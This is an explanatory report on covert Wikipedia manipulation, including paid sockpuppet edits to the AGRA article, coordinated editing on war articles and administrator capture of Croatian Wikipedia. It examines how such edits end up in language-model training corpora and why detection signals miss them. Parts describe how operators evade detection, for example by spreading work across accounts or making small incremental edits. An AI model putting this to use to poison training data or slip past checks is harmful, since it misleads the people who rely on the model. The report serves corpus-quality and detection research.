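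The behavior that the classifier measured has continued. From December 2021 to June 2025, 183 accounts each made some unrelated edits and then created one article about the composer David Woodard in a different language, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Volunteer Uncovers Decade-Long Campaign That Created 335 Articles About One Composer*. It is unclear whether anyone was paid. On any single wiki, the record showed one new account and one article about a musician. The pattern became obvious only when a volunteer compared language editions, and by then the campaign had produced articles in 335 languages.

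## Paid edits linked to Portland Communications, 2016 to 2024

Large organisations usually have a Wikipedia article already, so they have little use for firms that create new ones. They may instead want to buy a change to the existing page, as in the invented Tarnwick case. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, described a real trade in such changes in *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (January 2026). It reported that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had hired middlemen to make unwelcome facts less prominent in articles about clients such as the government of Qatar.

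The investigation linked 26 sockpuppets to one subcontractor, Web3 Consulting, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Seven Portland insiders said that partners at the firm had used Web3's founder for about a decade. Another Jerusalem Post article dates Web3's edits to 2016–2021 and the wider activity to 2016–2024. Wikipedia's volunteers had already suspected paid editing, and blocked the first accounts in 2020 and the whole network in 2024.

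The edit history showed what the accounts had changed but not who had paid for the changes. The claims about who paid depend on former Portland employees, whose trust took months to win.

Portland did not respond to the Bureau. It told The Guardian that it "does not have a relationship with the firm mentioned" and strictly follows platforms' guidelines. That statement leaves open whether Portland had a relationship with Web3 in the past. Portland has also said that it doesn't endorse editing Wikipedia, that the practice was never widespread among its employees, and that current staff don't do it.

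### Three edits to one article

The article on AGRA is the best material for testing provenance signals. AGRA, formerly the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, is a farming programme funded by the Gates Foundation. Its two main goals for 2020 were to double the yields and incomes of 30 million farming households and to halve food insecurity, according to The Conversation's *Africa's green revolution initiative has faltered*. In 2020, an assessment by Timothy Wise of Tufts University found that AGRA was failing to meet these goals.

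In *AGRA Exposed for Censoring Criticism of Its Green Revolution* (The Elephant, 2026), Wise describes edits to the Wikipedia article on AGRA. An account named "Abelina Müller" merged the "Goals" section into a new section with the misspelled heading "Stretegy" and moved the deadline from 2020 to 2021. An account named "Sw33t3stCl3mentin3" replaced the "Evaluation" section, which cited Wise's study, with a list of AGRA's own publications.

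Wise also found a third edit, which nobody has linked to Web3. In July 2021, someone without an account deleted a long "Critiques" section and inserted a defence of AGRA's policy on genetically modified crops. Wise isn't neutral, since one of the edits removed his work, but anyone can check his description against the article's public history.

U.S. Right to Know's *PR firm linked to Gates-backed AGRA edited Wikipedia to remove criticism* dates the sockpuppets' edits only to 2020 and 2021. The Wikipedia article's references narrow this down, because editors usually record the day they looked up a source. In a March 2026 copy of the article, *Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa*, both sources in the strategy section have an access date of 9 June 2021, and all three in the list of publications have one of 9 July 2021. The two edits were therefore probably about a month apart.

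| Edit | Account | Probable date | How long it stood | Snapshots that could include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline moved to 2021 | Abelina Müller | June 2021 | Still there in March 2026 | 112 |
| "Evaluation" section removed | Sw33t3stCl3mentin3 | July 2021 | About four and a half years | 108 |
| "Critiques" section removed | None | July 2021 | Less than a day | At most 1 |

The snapshot counts assume that Wikimedia kept to its timetable of two snapshots a month until the end of 2025 and one a month after that. An edit that lasts exactly a year appears in 24 snapshots on the old timetable. The second edit lasted much longer. The restored reference to Wise's study has an access date of 23 January 2026, nine days after the Bureau published its investigation.

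Web3 therefore did not need to time its edits to a snapshot. Unless a filter dropped the article, the March 2023 text in *Olmo 3* and the March 2025 text in *The Common Pile v0.1* both contain the article with the later deadline and without the study.

The edits probably have little effect on a model trained on either corpus. The "Critiques" section survived, and by early 2022 somebody had added an open letter saying that AGRA had "failed in its mission". A web corpus may also include news coverage of the study. Nobody has tested whether the edits changed any model's answers about AGRA.

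### An incomplete repair

U.S. Right to Know writes that Wikipedia reverted the edits after the investigation, but the article was only partly restored in the March 2026 copy. Wise's study was back, as one sentence under "Critiques". The list of AGRA's publications was still there, and the strategy section still gave the end of 2021 as the deadline, although the article's opening sentence gave 2020. Later in 2026, the sentence about the study disappeared again. That may have been an ordinary editorial decision, but a corpus built from the later text would also lack the study.

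The changed deadline was hard to spot because 2021 was a real AGRA deadline, but for a different goal. In 2017, AGRA launched a five-year strategy that aimed to "increase incomes and improve food security" for 30 million households by 2021 (Chakamba, 2022, *AGRA has failed to improve Africa's food security, report finds*). AGRA's own description in ReliefWeb's *AGRA* has nearly the same wording. Neither includes a goal of doubling anything. The strategy section attached the 2021 date to the older, more ambitious goal, which gave AGRA an extra year to meet a target it was already missing.

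A volunteer who checked the date would have found it in respectable sources. They would have seen the problem only by comparing the wording of two sets of goals, which is hard for someone checking dozens of edits an hour.

Chakamba also reports that a 2022 independent evaluation found AGRA had missed its headline goal for incomes and food security. According to The Elephant, the Wikipedia article didn't mention this evaluation. No provenance signal can detect such an omission, because the edit history records only text that somebody once added.

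### What the signals would have shown in 2021

*Deletion size* would have flagged the second edit, which removed a whole section. The net change in page size would have understated the loss because the edit also added a list of publications. In the March 2026 copy, that list has about 340 characters of text plus three references.

Checking the age of the deleted text would have helped less here than in the Tarnwick case. Wise published his study in July 2020, so the passage about it was at most a year old when the account removed it.

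The first edit would have been much harder to detect by size, because moving the deadline changes only one digit. The account also reorganised a section, but a program that identifies moved text, as WikiTrust did, would count much of that as rearrangement. A filter strict enough to flag this edit would also flag a large part of Wikipedia's routine tidying.

*Account age* may not have helped either. Web3 operated for about five years, long enough to let accounts age before using them on a client's page. If the two accounts were new replacements for some that volunteers blocked in 2020, their recent creation would have been a weak warning sign.

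Checking whether the editor had an account would have been simpler, but misleading. The multilingual revert-risk model would have given both edits linked to Web3 lower scores because their editors had accounts. The edit made without an account was the one that volunteers undid the same day. One page can't show that the missing account was the reason, since that edit was also long and openly defensive, but the outcome matches the pattern in the model's training data.

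Revert history would not have flagged the two sockpuppet edits. Whoever restored the "Critiques" section in July 2021 had probably seen a version of the page with the changed deadline, and left the deadline alone. WikiTrust would have counted this as approval and raised Abelina Müller's reputation.

Both edits probably still count as good today because a hash comparison finds no revert. Somebody added the study back by hand instead of restoring the old page exactly, which would have erased four and a half years of other people's work.

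*Links between accounts* would have been weak evidence on this page alone, because two sincere supporters of AGRA might also have made favourable changes a month apart, as these two accounts did. The network's edits to other articles would have been stronger evidence. According to The Jerusalem Post, these included articles on Qatar, a business owned by two Qatari billionaires, and a dispute over Libya's sovereign wealth fund. Few volunteers follow all of these subjects as well as African agriculture, so accounts whose combined interests resemble a client list are more suspicious than accounts that share an interest in football.

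An operator can defeat this check by using separate accounts for each client. Investigators then need another connection, such as a shared habit of phrasing or a slip like the one that exposed the firm Smallbones described. A misspelling like "Stretegy" would be worth searching for, although many honest editors also make spelling mistakes.

Of the 29 references in the March 2026 copy, 19 have access dates between 6 May and 9 July 2021, so somebody rewrote much of the article in about nine weeks. The dates don't show who did it or why. A keen volunteer or a university class could produce the same burst of activity, and AGRA says its own communications staff were supposed to handle updates. The cluster of dates would still have been a reason to read the page's history for those weeks.

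### The blocks came before the repair

Volunteers had blocked the whole network by the end of 2024, but they didn't restore the study until January 2026. Blocking an account stops new edits, but its old edits remain until somebody reverts them. At least 25 of the 108 snapshots without the "Evaluation" section therefore date from after the blocks.

A corpus builder could have flagged both changes to the AGRA article, including the new deadline, at least a year before the Bureau's story by using a program that looked for surviving edits by accounts blocked for paid editing. This wouldn't have required judging the text, measuring the deletion or identifying the client.

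The method would not have worked in 2021, because nobody had blocked these accounts yet. *Olmo 3*'s developers could have used it on their March 2023 text only if they checked again before the model's release in late 2025. It would also flag harmless edits, since sockpuppets often make ordinary edits to look genuine.

### From in-house edits to middlemen

Portland's earlier edits had been easier to trace. In 2012, the British MP Tom Watson discovered that the firm had tried to remove mention of Stella Artois, a client's beer, from a Wikipedia page about the term "wife-beater", a nickname for the drink. Portland didn't deny making changes for clients and said it had made them openly and within Wikipedia's rules.

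According to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, the firm responded to such exposure by hiring a middleman. "The question was how we could keep doing it without getting caught," a former employee said. After that, the edits no longer came from the firm's own offices, so an investigator could not have found them by checking Portland's internet addresses, which had been the most direct link between the firm and its edits.

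Using many accounts weakened other signals. One account that improves a dozen clients' pages builds up a revealing edit history, but if 26 accounts share the work, each history is shorter and less obvious. Edits from several accounts can also look like independent agreement, which matters on a page with only a handful of active editors. In the AGRA case, one persona changed the goals and another removed the evaluation.

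The third change was to the text itself, where the Bureau found that editors working for Qatar had reworded criticism or buried it under more favourable material. Suppose a 10,000-byte article has a 1,000-byte passage on the deaths of construction workers. If an editor adds 10,000 bytes about stadiums and diplomacy above it, the passage falls from 10% of the article to 5%, although the edit deletes zero bytes.

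Burying criticism low in an article probably works better on people than on language models, because many readers stop after the first few paragraphs, while a model trains on the whole article unless its developers truncate it. The criticism stays in the corpus, but a model may still pick up the more flattering emphasis.

Alberto Fittarelli of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told the Bureau that professionals know "small, incremental changes are likely to stick for longer". The AGRA edits fit that description, since the changed deadline lasted longer than the section's removal. But the removal also lasted four and a half years, so the size of that edit did Web3 little harm.

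The network also never fully switched from removing text to burying it. In October 2019, according to The Jerusalem Post, it erased every mention of a lawsuit from the article on the Qatari billionaires' business. The claimants had accused the two men of channelling money to a Syrian terrorist group. The network removed the "Evaluation" section from AGRA's article almost two years later, near the end of Web3's known activity. The firm knew subtler methods but still deleted whole passages, perhaps because it kept getting away with it.

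It remains unclear who was responsible for the AGRA edits. AGRA confirmed to the Bureau that it had hired Portland but said it had no knowledge of Web3. The Gates Foundation, which had also used Portland, told Wise that it was not involved in any effort to edit pages about AGRA. Claire Wilmot, the investigation's lead reporter, examined only one network in detail and thinks there are many more. Volunteers had already caught that network, so its edits may be easier to detect than those of firms nobody has found.

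## The Russo-Ukrainian war article and the search for coordination

The AGRA case suggested that two accounts are more suspicious when they overlap on many pages than when they agree on one. In *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (2022), Miller, Smith and colleagues looked for such overlaps among accounts that had edited English Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian war. The study came from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that researches extremism and disinformation, and CASM Technology, a social media analysis company.

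Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian war dates from 2014. By 1 March 2022, less than a week after Russia's full-scale invasion, 1,766 users had made 7,905 edits to it. Wikipedia had blocked 89 of these users. Three were faulty bots, and the study covered the other 86. Forty-one of the blocks were for suspected sockpuppetry, and others were for abuse, vandalism or persistent unsourced claims.

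### The co-editing network

The team listed every page that the 86 accounts had edited, 332,990 in all, and built a network linking each account to the pages it had edited. They then dropped the pages that only one of the accounts had edited, which left 22,335 pages and 53,552 links.

Suppose that account A has edited the articles on Kyiv, Odesa and the Boeing 737, account B has edited Kyiv and Odesa, and account C has edited the Boeing 737 and a film. The map leaves out the film because only C edited it. A and B appear close together because they share two pages, while C stays on the map only because it shares the Boeing 737 page with A.

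One cluster on the real map consisted of pages about Judaism and Poland. In another, three accounts had edited many of the same pages about airports and airlines. A third covered Iraq, Libya and the Islamic State group, and included accounts that investigators had already identified as sockpuppets. Miller and colleagues point out that a cluster doesn't prove coordination, since people with the same interests also edit the same pages.

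Overlap is especially likely here because the 86 accounts had made 794,771 revisions, or more than 9,000 each on average. Two strangers who each edit 5,000 articles chosen at random from 7 million will share three or four, but they will share about 500 if they both choose from the same 50,000 articles on Eastern Europe. The map has no baseline for this kind of overlap, so it can't distinguish coordinated accounts from editors who are interested in the same topic.

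Miller and colleagues suggest that the map may reveal operators who split their work among several accounts to avoid attention. They quote a 2021 investigation of two accounts that edited similar subjects but hardly ever the same articles. For example, one had worked on the iPhone 12 article and the other on the iPhone 13 article. The map is badly suited to finding such pairs because it drops any page that only one account has edited. It would have connected these two accounts only because they had also made similar edits to two shared articles, a few hours apart, and a more careful operator would have avoided that overlap.

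### Shared links

The 86 accounts made 681 edits to the war article, 8.6% of all edits to it. Those edits added links to 347 web domains. Analysts checked each domain against two existing lists of state-backed or biased outlets, and researched any that the lists didn't cover. They found 22 edits with links to outlets they considered state-sponsored or state-affiliated. They read all 22 and judged 16 to be contentious and consistent with Kremlin messaging. Some added Kremlin press statements, and others changed the wording to make pro-Western accounts of events sound less objective.

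The link filter reduced the number of edits to read from 681 to 22, and almost three quarters of those were relevant. Its recall is unknown because the study doesn't report how many of the other 659 edits were contentious. The filter would also miss any edit that only removes text, such as the deletion of AGRA's "Critiques" section.

The team then drew a second map, linking both blocked and unblocked editors to the exact web addresses they had added to the article. Two known sockpuppets appeared close together, and an unblocked user without an account had added one of the same addresses. When the researchers compared the edits, the unblocked user's matched a sockpuppet's almost word for word.

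A shared URL is much better evidence that two edits are linked than a shared domain. Thousands of editors have cited RT, the Russian state broadcaster, but few would choose the same RT story and describe it in the same words. The revision numbers in the study's footnotes show that the unregistered edit came first. The sockpuppet's owner may have made both edits, or may have innocently restored a stranger's text after somebody reverted it.

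Miller and colleagues also searched the accounts' edits to every other page and found 2,421 that added state-affiliated links, spread over 667 pages. These results don't support very well their view that the method could identify other pages under threat with high precision. The page with the most such edits, 243, was a list of traffic collisions from 2010 to 2014, and an editor looking for a source on a bus crash in Russia will often find a Russian news agency. Lists of armed clashes in the North Caucasus came next. The war article had 39 such edits, and the 2021 Formula One season had 24.

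The study did not compare the blocked accounts with ordinary editors, as its authors acknowledge. State-affiliated links appeared in 3.2% of the blocked accounts' edits to the war article, but unblocked editors may have added them just as often. The team also didn't test the method on accounts whose status was unknown, so the study describes only accounts that Wikipedia had already blocked.

### Clustering edits by meaning

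*Identifying Sock-Puppets on Wikipedia*, a 2024 follow-up by Prieto Chavana, Inskip and colleagues, added a comparison group. The study covered 855 blocked and 1,133 unblocked editors of 48 pages about Ukraine, who together made 13,483 edits.

For each change, a language model converted the text before and the text after into two lists of numbers, which are similar for texts with similar meanings. The team averaged these numbers over all of each editor's changes and grouped editors with similar averages into 176 clusters.

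The clustering didn't separate blocked editors from unblocked ones, even though the team had picked the settings that best grouped editors by the reason for their block. Most clusters reflected a page or a topic. Editors on opposite sides of a dispute probably ended up in the same cluster because they were changing the same sentences.

Six small clusters were more useful. In one, four of the eight editors were sockpuppets of one person fighting over casualty details. Another contained three accounts of one person who kept changing Ukraine's location from Eastern to Central Europe. In a third, seven unregistered editors made nine nearly identical edits, each removing a link to the article on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, the airliner that Russian-controlled forces shot down in 2014. Their IP addresses all came from one range. Outsiders can no longer check this because temporary accounts now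 hide the addresses.

Flagging whole clusters would catch too many other editors. About 16% of the editors in the sample had been blocked for sockpuppetry, and the share was no higher than 60% in any cluster. Prieto Chavana and colleagues recommend examining only accounts whose edits are extremely similar.

The averaging also favours a patient attacker. If an account makes 200 routine edits and one paid edit, the paid edit hardly changes its average. Small changes are also hard to detect because the model's input includes the surrounding sentence as well as the changed word, and the context can obscure the change.

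### What the articles' editors saw

The editors of these pages have evidence that a map doesn't contain, such as how an account behaves when challenged. *Wikipedia in Wartime* (Kurek, Budak and Gilbert, 2024) reports interviews with 13 experienced editors of English Wikipedia's articles on the war. They described heavy disruption by both Russia-aligned and Ukraine-aligned accounts but saw no conclusive evidence that either state was running an operation. One said that if this was an organised effort, it was at best "a disorganized information campaign".

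Some editors thought they had seen clearer coordination elsewhere. On articles about Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan fought over, one editor was convinced that state actors had supported the Azerbaijani side. The signs included recruitment on Facebook, wording copied from government press releases, and a seemingly endless supply of editors who didn't mind being blocked. Somebody had also uploaded photographs of Azerbaijan's president that only the official press pool could have taken. A corpus builder could find the copied wording by comparing the articles with the press releases, but the Facebook recruitment would leave no trace in the edit history.

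Another editor suspected that paid editors ran some of the Russia-aligned accounts between 2014 and 2016. These accounts edited only during working hours and made the same change in article after article, such as describing Donetsk as a Russian city instead of a Ukrainian one. When an administrator blocked one, its user didn't protest, and another account soon took over. Ukraine-aligned editors in the same years argued and appealed when blocked. The editor saw no such pattern of suspected paid editing after the 2022 invasion.

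Part of the reason may be that Wikipedia quickly restricted who could edit. Within 12 hours of the invasion article's creation, only accounts with more than 500 edits and 30 days' experience could change it. Administrators later extended this rule to the whole subject. The interviewed editors agreed that the rule reduced disruption but did not end it.

The restriction also makes account age and edit counts less useful as signals, because the page already excludes all new accounts. According to Kurek and colleagues, experienced accounts did more damage than new ones because they knew the rules and could apply them selectively. For example, some editors gave Vladimir Putin the title of president but argued that Volodymyr Zelenskyy didn't need one. An edit like that may delete a single word and add no links.

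Thirteen interviews can't rule out a state operation. Kurek and colleagues found three of the participants through other participants' recommendations, and a skilled operation would try to avoid being noticed by the kind of people they interviewed. One interviewee said it was very hard to distinguish someone paid by the Russian state from someone who watches Russian state television.

### Detecting sockpuppets by style and behaviour

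Other researchers have studied the narrower question of whether two accounts belong to the same person. On Wikipedia, people decide this case by case. An editor submits evidence such as shared topics or suspicious timing, an administrator reviews it, and a CheckUser may look at the technical records.

To automate part of this work, Solorio, Hasan and Mizan collected 623 cases (*Sockpuppet Detection in Wikipedia*, 2013). Investigators had confirmed 305 of them and rejected 105, and the researchers created the other 213 by pairing editors who had never been under investigation. They used comments from discussion pages, where people write more freely than in articles. In one confirmed case, both accounts left out the space after a full stop.

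Their classifier compared the two accounts' comments and scored 73% on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall. By the usual formula, a rule that calls every pair a match would have scored about 66% on these cases, so writing style added only a little. The researchers had also removed about 80 cases in which the accounts had written nothing on discussion pages, and a careful person running a sockpuppet can easily avoid those pages.

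Behaviour seems to be harder to disguise. Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022), in *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, studied 8,551 people who opened a new account after Wikipedia had blocked an earlier one. On average, a person's two accounts shared 12% of the pages that either had edited, compared with 0.01% for unrelated pairs of malicious accounts. After a new account's first three edits, their classifier distinguished evaders from honest newcomers with an AUROC of 0.85. At the time of the second block, it distinguished evaders from other malicious users with an AUROC of 0.90.

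In about a third of the pairs, the second account lasted longer than the first. These more successful evaders chose less similar usernames and swore less than before. But they returned to their old pages slightly more often than the other evaders did (13.6% overlap versus 11.5%), apparently because their reason for editing had not changed.

These results cover only evaders whose second account Wikipedia also caught. In practice, a detector would have to compare each new account with many old ones. If it checks one new account against 10,000 blocked accounts with a false positive rate of 1% per comparison, it will produce about 100 false matches.

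Raszewski and De Kock (2025), in *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, tried to adapt a detector to each suspect. They gathered 23,610 investigations, of which 13,549 were usable. Meta-learning trains a starting model that can adjust quickly to one person's habits from a few examples, whereas earlier systems learned how sockpuppets write in general. In each test, the model learned from one account in a group, then had to distinguish edits by the group's other accounts from edits by unrelated people. It used only page titles and edit comments.

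The AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.68 for the same model without meta-learning. Precision rose from 60% to 69%, while recall barely changed at 71%. The model did badly when a group left comments blank or wrote only the name of the section, because many honest editors do that too.

About a third of the test edits came from sockpuppets, so these figures imply a false positive rate of roughly 16%. If sockpuppets made 1% of the edits under review, precision would be about 4%. Raszewski and De Kock say the system could give human investigators leads but can't replace them.

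A correct match can also harm the editor it identifies. Wikipedia allows people to have more than one account if they don't use them deceptively. Some editors keep a separate account for dangerous political subjects, and governments have imprisoned people for editing Wikipedia. Raszewski and De Kock warn that their method has no safeguard against exposing such accounts. A corpus builder could use suspected matches to choose text for review without publishing them, but anyone who obtained the code could run it on the same public records.

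### How small a group can be and still be detectable

All of these methods look for accounts that resemble each other, but they don't show how much the accounts of independent people would resemble each other. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, treat this question as a hypothesis test. They tested their method on 26 known influence operations on social media, but much of the mathematics would also apply to pairs of Wikipedia editors.

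The test starts with two accounts that have acted on the same item, for example by sharing the same link. It measures the average time between one account's action and the other's. A program then redraws the times at random 100 times, following a null model, which is a set of assumptions about how independent people behave. If few of the random versions have gaps as short as the real one, the pair gets a low p-value. After combining the p-values for all the items that the two accounts share, the researchers calculate a score:

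score = −ln(p) − 1

Independent pairs average zero, and coordinated pairs score higher. A coordinated group of k accounts among n therefore appears as a block of raised scores in a large table of mostly random ones. For small groups, two approximate thresholds determine whether the block can be found:

no test is reliable below an average score of √(2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1))

fast tests work above an average score of √n / (k − 1)

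Between the two, checking every possible group might succeed but would take far too long. For large groups, adding up all the scores works better, and the threshold for fast tests becomes √(2n(n − 1)) / (k(k − 1)).

The table applies these formulas to a population of 1,766 editors, the same number as the war article has. The geometric mean of the p-value for an independent pair is 0.37.

| Accounts in the group | Average score that fast tests need | Typical p-value per pair |
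|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 0.00001 |

A group of 100 accounts has 4,950 pairs, so their combined score can be high even if each pair looks almost innocent. A group of five has only ten pairs, so each pair must look extremely suspicious. With 100 random versions per item, two accounts could reach a score of 10.5 only by acting at nearly the same time on about five shared items. The two sockpuppets that changed AGRA's article acted about a month apart, so a timing test on that page would probably have found nothing.

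These thresholds assume that every pair has been tested, and they can be lower when most accounts share no items. They also rise with the number of accounts. Among 100,000 accounts, a group of 20 would need an average score of 16.6 instead of 2.2. An investigator therefore gains a lot by first narrowing the search, say to the editors of articles about one country, provided that the whole group is among them.

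Combining different kinds of evidence also lowers the thresholds. If M kinds are independent and equally strong, and every pair can be tested on all of them, each threshold is divided by √M. On a wiki, the kinds might be shared pages, shared sources, similar wording and timing. Four kinds would halve the threshold for a group of five, from 10.5 to about 5.3, which is still very high.

The real gain from combining the data was smaller. Iannucci and colleagues had data on seven kinds of social media activity, but the typical pair of accounts overlapped in only one or two, and different members of an operation took part in different kinds. An operation was easy to detect in the combined data only if it was already easy to detect in at least one kind alone.

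The share of cases that the theory classed as easy ranged from 36% to 84%, depending on which of four null models was used. Each case was one operation, judged either on one kind of activity or on all kinds combined. The difficulty is deciding which coincidences count as normal. Kurek and colleagues describe an example from Wikipedia. In December 2022, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations complained that Wikipedia had deleted an article about a war memorial in Donetsk. Unregistered users then flooded the deleted article's discussion page. A test that ignored the ambassador's complaint would have misclassified them as a coordinated group.

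The results are also a reason for caution about maps like the one by Miller and colleagues. Under one null model, 51 cases were in theory impossible to detect. A search program still found a significantly dense group of accounts in 47 of them, but only 15 of the groups it returned contained more members of the operation than random selection would explain. Even in the easy cases, the best method typically found only about a third of an operation's accounts, although the researchers had given it the number to look for.

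Small, careful groups may be even harder to find than these figures indicate. The simplest null models, which ignore people's daily routines, recovered the known operations best. Iannucci and colleagues think this may be because platforms mostly catch accounts that don't try to imitate ordinary timing, so better-hidden ones never enter the test data.

### Links to the Pravda network

A suspicious source can be a signal even when only one account adds it. The best-known recent example is the Pravda network, a group of Russian websites that republish state media and pro-Kremlin posts in bulk. By November 2026, it had published more than 15 million articles on 88 sites in 47 languages, according to *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (Nelly P., 2026), a report from the Finnish research company CheckFirst. The European Union has imposed sanctions on the company linked to the network.

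CheckFirst and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found 1,907 links to the Pravda network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages (*Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X*, DFRLab, 2025). Russian Wikipedia had 922 of them, Ukrainian 580 and English 133. The network has published millions more articles since, so the count may be out of date.

English Wikipedia's editors had agreed before the 2022 invasion not to accept most Russian state media as sources. The Pravda sites can get around such a rule by republishing the same material under other domain names. Rules also vary between languages, so an outlet that one Wikipedia bans may be acceptable on another. DFRLab doesn't report whether editors removed the links it found.

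DFRLab interprets the pattern of links as a sign of strategy, but its findings also allow a more ordinary explanation. Many of the pages on Ukrainian Wikipedia documented Russian military losses and called the war an invasion, which a pro-Kremlin campaign would be unlikely to want. The most frequently cited site was an early one, crimea-news, which editors looking for local news from Crimea may have used without knowing who ran it.

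Professional writers make the same mistake. ISD's *Link by link* (2025) found that 919 websites outside the Pravda network had linked to it in a year. The researchers reviewed one page from each of the 303 English-language sites, and 81% of those pages treated the Pravda article as credible. They included pages from The Atlantic and Politico. A link to the network is therefore a good reason to check a sentence, but poor evidence that whoever added it meant to deceive.

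The edit history can help separate the two. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* describes a study of tens of thousands of revisions to find when editors added or removed such references. With records like these, a corpus builder could see whether 20 links came from 20 people over ten years or from one new account in an afternoon.

Russian operators may also be trying to avoid Wikipedia's editors altogether. Baker and Bengani (2026) report in *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* that leaked documents from a private Russian agency describe a plan for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks, meant to influence both people and chatbots. The owner of such a reference site decides who can revert an edit and whether the public can see the edit history.

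## Croatian Wikipedia and distortion by trusted editors

A group can gain similar control over a genuine Wikipedia if its members become the administrators. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of far-right administrators decided what stayed in Croatian Wikipedia's articles and who could edit them. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Croatian WP Disinformation Assessment* (2021) calls this "project capture", by analogy with state capture, in which private interests take over a government's institutions. According to Smallbones (2021), in *Croatian Wikipedia*, an outside expert and native speaker of Serbo-Croatian wrote the assessment and stayed anonymous, presumably to avoid harassment.

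### What the group distorted

The best-known example is the article on Jasenovac, a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. The English, German, French and Spanish Wikipedias called it a "concentration and extermination camp". *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2023) reports that the Croatian article called it a "collection and labor camp" between 2017 and 2020. The article also gave Holocaust deniers' much lower estimates of the death toll the same weight as historians' figures. Other articles played down the United Nations' war crimes convictions of Croatians who fought in the 1990s.

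Editors had complained about the distortion since about 2007, and the press had covered it since 2010. Milekić (2018), in *Croatian-language Wikipedia*, described the Jasenovac article while the distorted version was still live. Google trained multilingual BERT on Wikipedia around that time, so the model probably learned some of its Croatian from the distorted articles.

### How the group kept control

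Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, most of them editors or administrators of the Croatian and Serbian Wikipedias. Croatian Wikipedia's founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators took over. For a while, one of their leaders was "practically the only active bureaucrat", a user who can appoint and remove administrators. Another leader coordinated the group through private channels on Discord and Telegram, and installed friendly administrators and two CheckUsers. An interviewee said that one of the CheckUsers later fabricated technical data to support a claim of innocence.

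The administrators reverted their critics and blocked them freely. One blocked an editor for pointing out the far-right bias, citing a rule against hate speech. Administrators also watched for new users' edits on LGBT subjects and repeatedly deleted those edits over small points of language or style. Croatian Wikipedia had no written policy on blocking, and its page about administrators described no way to remove one.

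The group used sockpuppets to rig elections for administrators. Serbian Wikipedia made this harder by requiring voters to have had an active account for at least three months and made a minimum number of recent edits. Its founders had also given administrator powers to almost anyone who stayed for a month, which produced a politically mixed leadership.

The capture ended when volunteers from across Wikimedia's projects intervened, banning the leading administrator, Kubura, from every Wikimedia site in November 2020. One participant in the discussion of the ban said Kubura had an "army of socks". Other administrators lost their powers, former editors started to return, and volunteers began rewriting the articles. The foundation's assessment warned that the banned administrators might try to retake the wiki with new accounts.

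Two former administrators did not answer interview requests from Kharazian and colleagues, so the details of how the group operated come mainly from its opponents. The assessment reached much the same conclusion about the capture itself.

### Why reputation scores would favour the distorters

A score like WikiTrust's, which rewards authors whose work later editors keep, would have ranked this group highly. Take an invented dispute over a page like the one on Jasenovac. Iva is a newcomer with a reputation of 0.1. Marko and Luka are administrators who share a view of the war and have a reputation of 1,000 each. Iva adds 100 words about the number of deaths. The simplified WikiTrust formula gives these scores:

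| Revision | Judge's weight | Iva | Marko | Luka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Iva adds the passage | – | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2. Marko removes it | 6.9 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3. Iva restores it | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4. Luka removes it again | 6.9 | 0 | 1,006.9 | 1,000 |
| 5. Marko fixes a comma elsewhere | 6.9 | 0 | 1,006.9 | 1,006.9 |

Marko's removal of the passage reduces Iva's reputation to zero. When Iva restores the passage, the formula counts the edit against Marko but gives it a weight of log(1 + 0), which is zero, because Iva has no reputation. Luka's removal of the passage then raises Marko's score, and Marko's comma edit raises Luka's. If Marko or Luka blocks Iva, the page loses the only editor who disagrees with them.

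A critic with a good record would do only slightly better. If Iva had started at 147, Marko would have lost 4.9 points for restoring the passage but gained 6.9 from Luka's support.

Other signals fail for the same reason. A model trained on this wiki's reverts would learn to associate adding "extermination camp" to the article with being reverted, and would rate accurate corrections as risky. Text age is also misleading, because the distorted wording survived for years with the approval of reputable accounts. The volunteers who rewrote such articles after 2020 would have looked like attackers, since they were deleting old text that trusted editors had kept. Their work would barely have lowered the distorters' scores, because WikiTrust scores an edit using only the next few revisions.

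### Possible repairs

Comparing language editions would have flagged the Jasenovac article, because the Croatian version differed from four large Wikipedias that agreed with each other. But an edition can differ from the others and still be right. Kharazian and colleagues cite research on articles about the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. The Dutch article focused on the fall of the town and the English one on the massacre, while the Croatian and Bosnian articles described a genocide. International courts have ruled that it was genocide, so a filter based on the larger editions' framing could have penalised a well-founded description.

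Agreement between editions can also be misleading, as shown by the campaign that placed articles about one composer in 335 languages. Many articles on local subjects exist in only one language, so there is no other edition to compare them with.

A corpus builder could instead measure how concentrated power is, for example by adding up the squares of each administrator's share of all blocks. But a small, honestly run wiki can score almost the same as one dominated by a single administrator. The total is 0.52 if one administrator makes 70% of the blocks and three others make 10% each, and 0.50 if two honest administrators split the work equally. The number of active editors is no better a guide. Croatian Wikipedia averaged 181 a month, compared with 44 on the Bosnian edition and 40 on the Serbo-Croatian one, and neither smaller edition suffered a similar takeover.

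A wiki's rules may be more informative than its numbers. A builder could check whether the wiki has a working procedure for removing administrators and whether new accounts can vote in elections. However, these checks are slow to reflect changes in who controls a wiki. Croatian Wikipedia's page on administrators still had no removal procedure in June 2021, months after the group had lost control.

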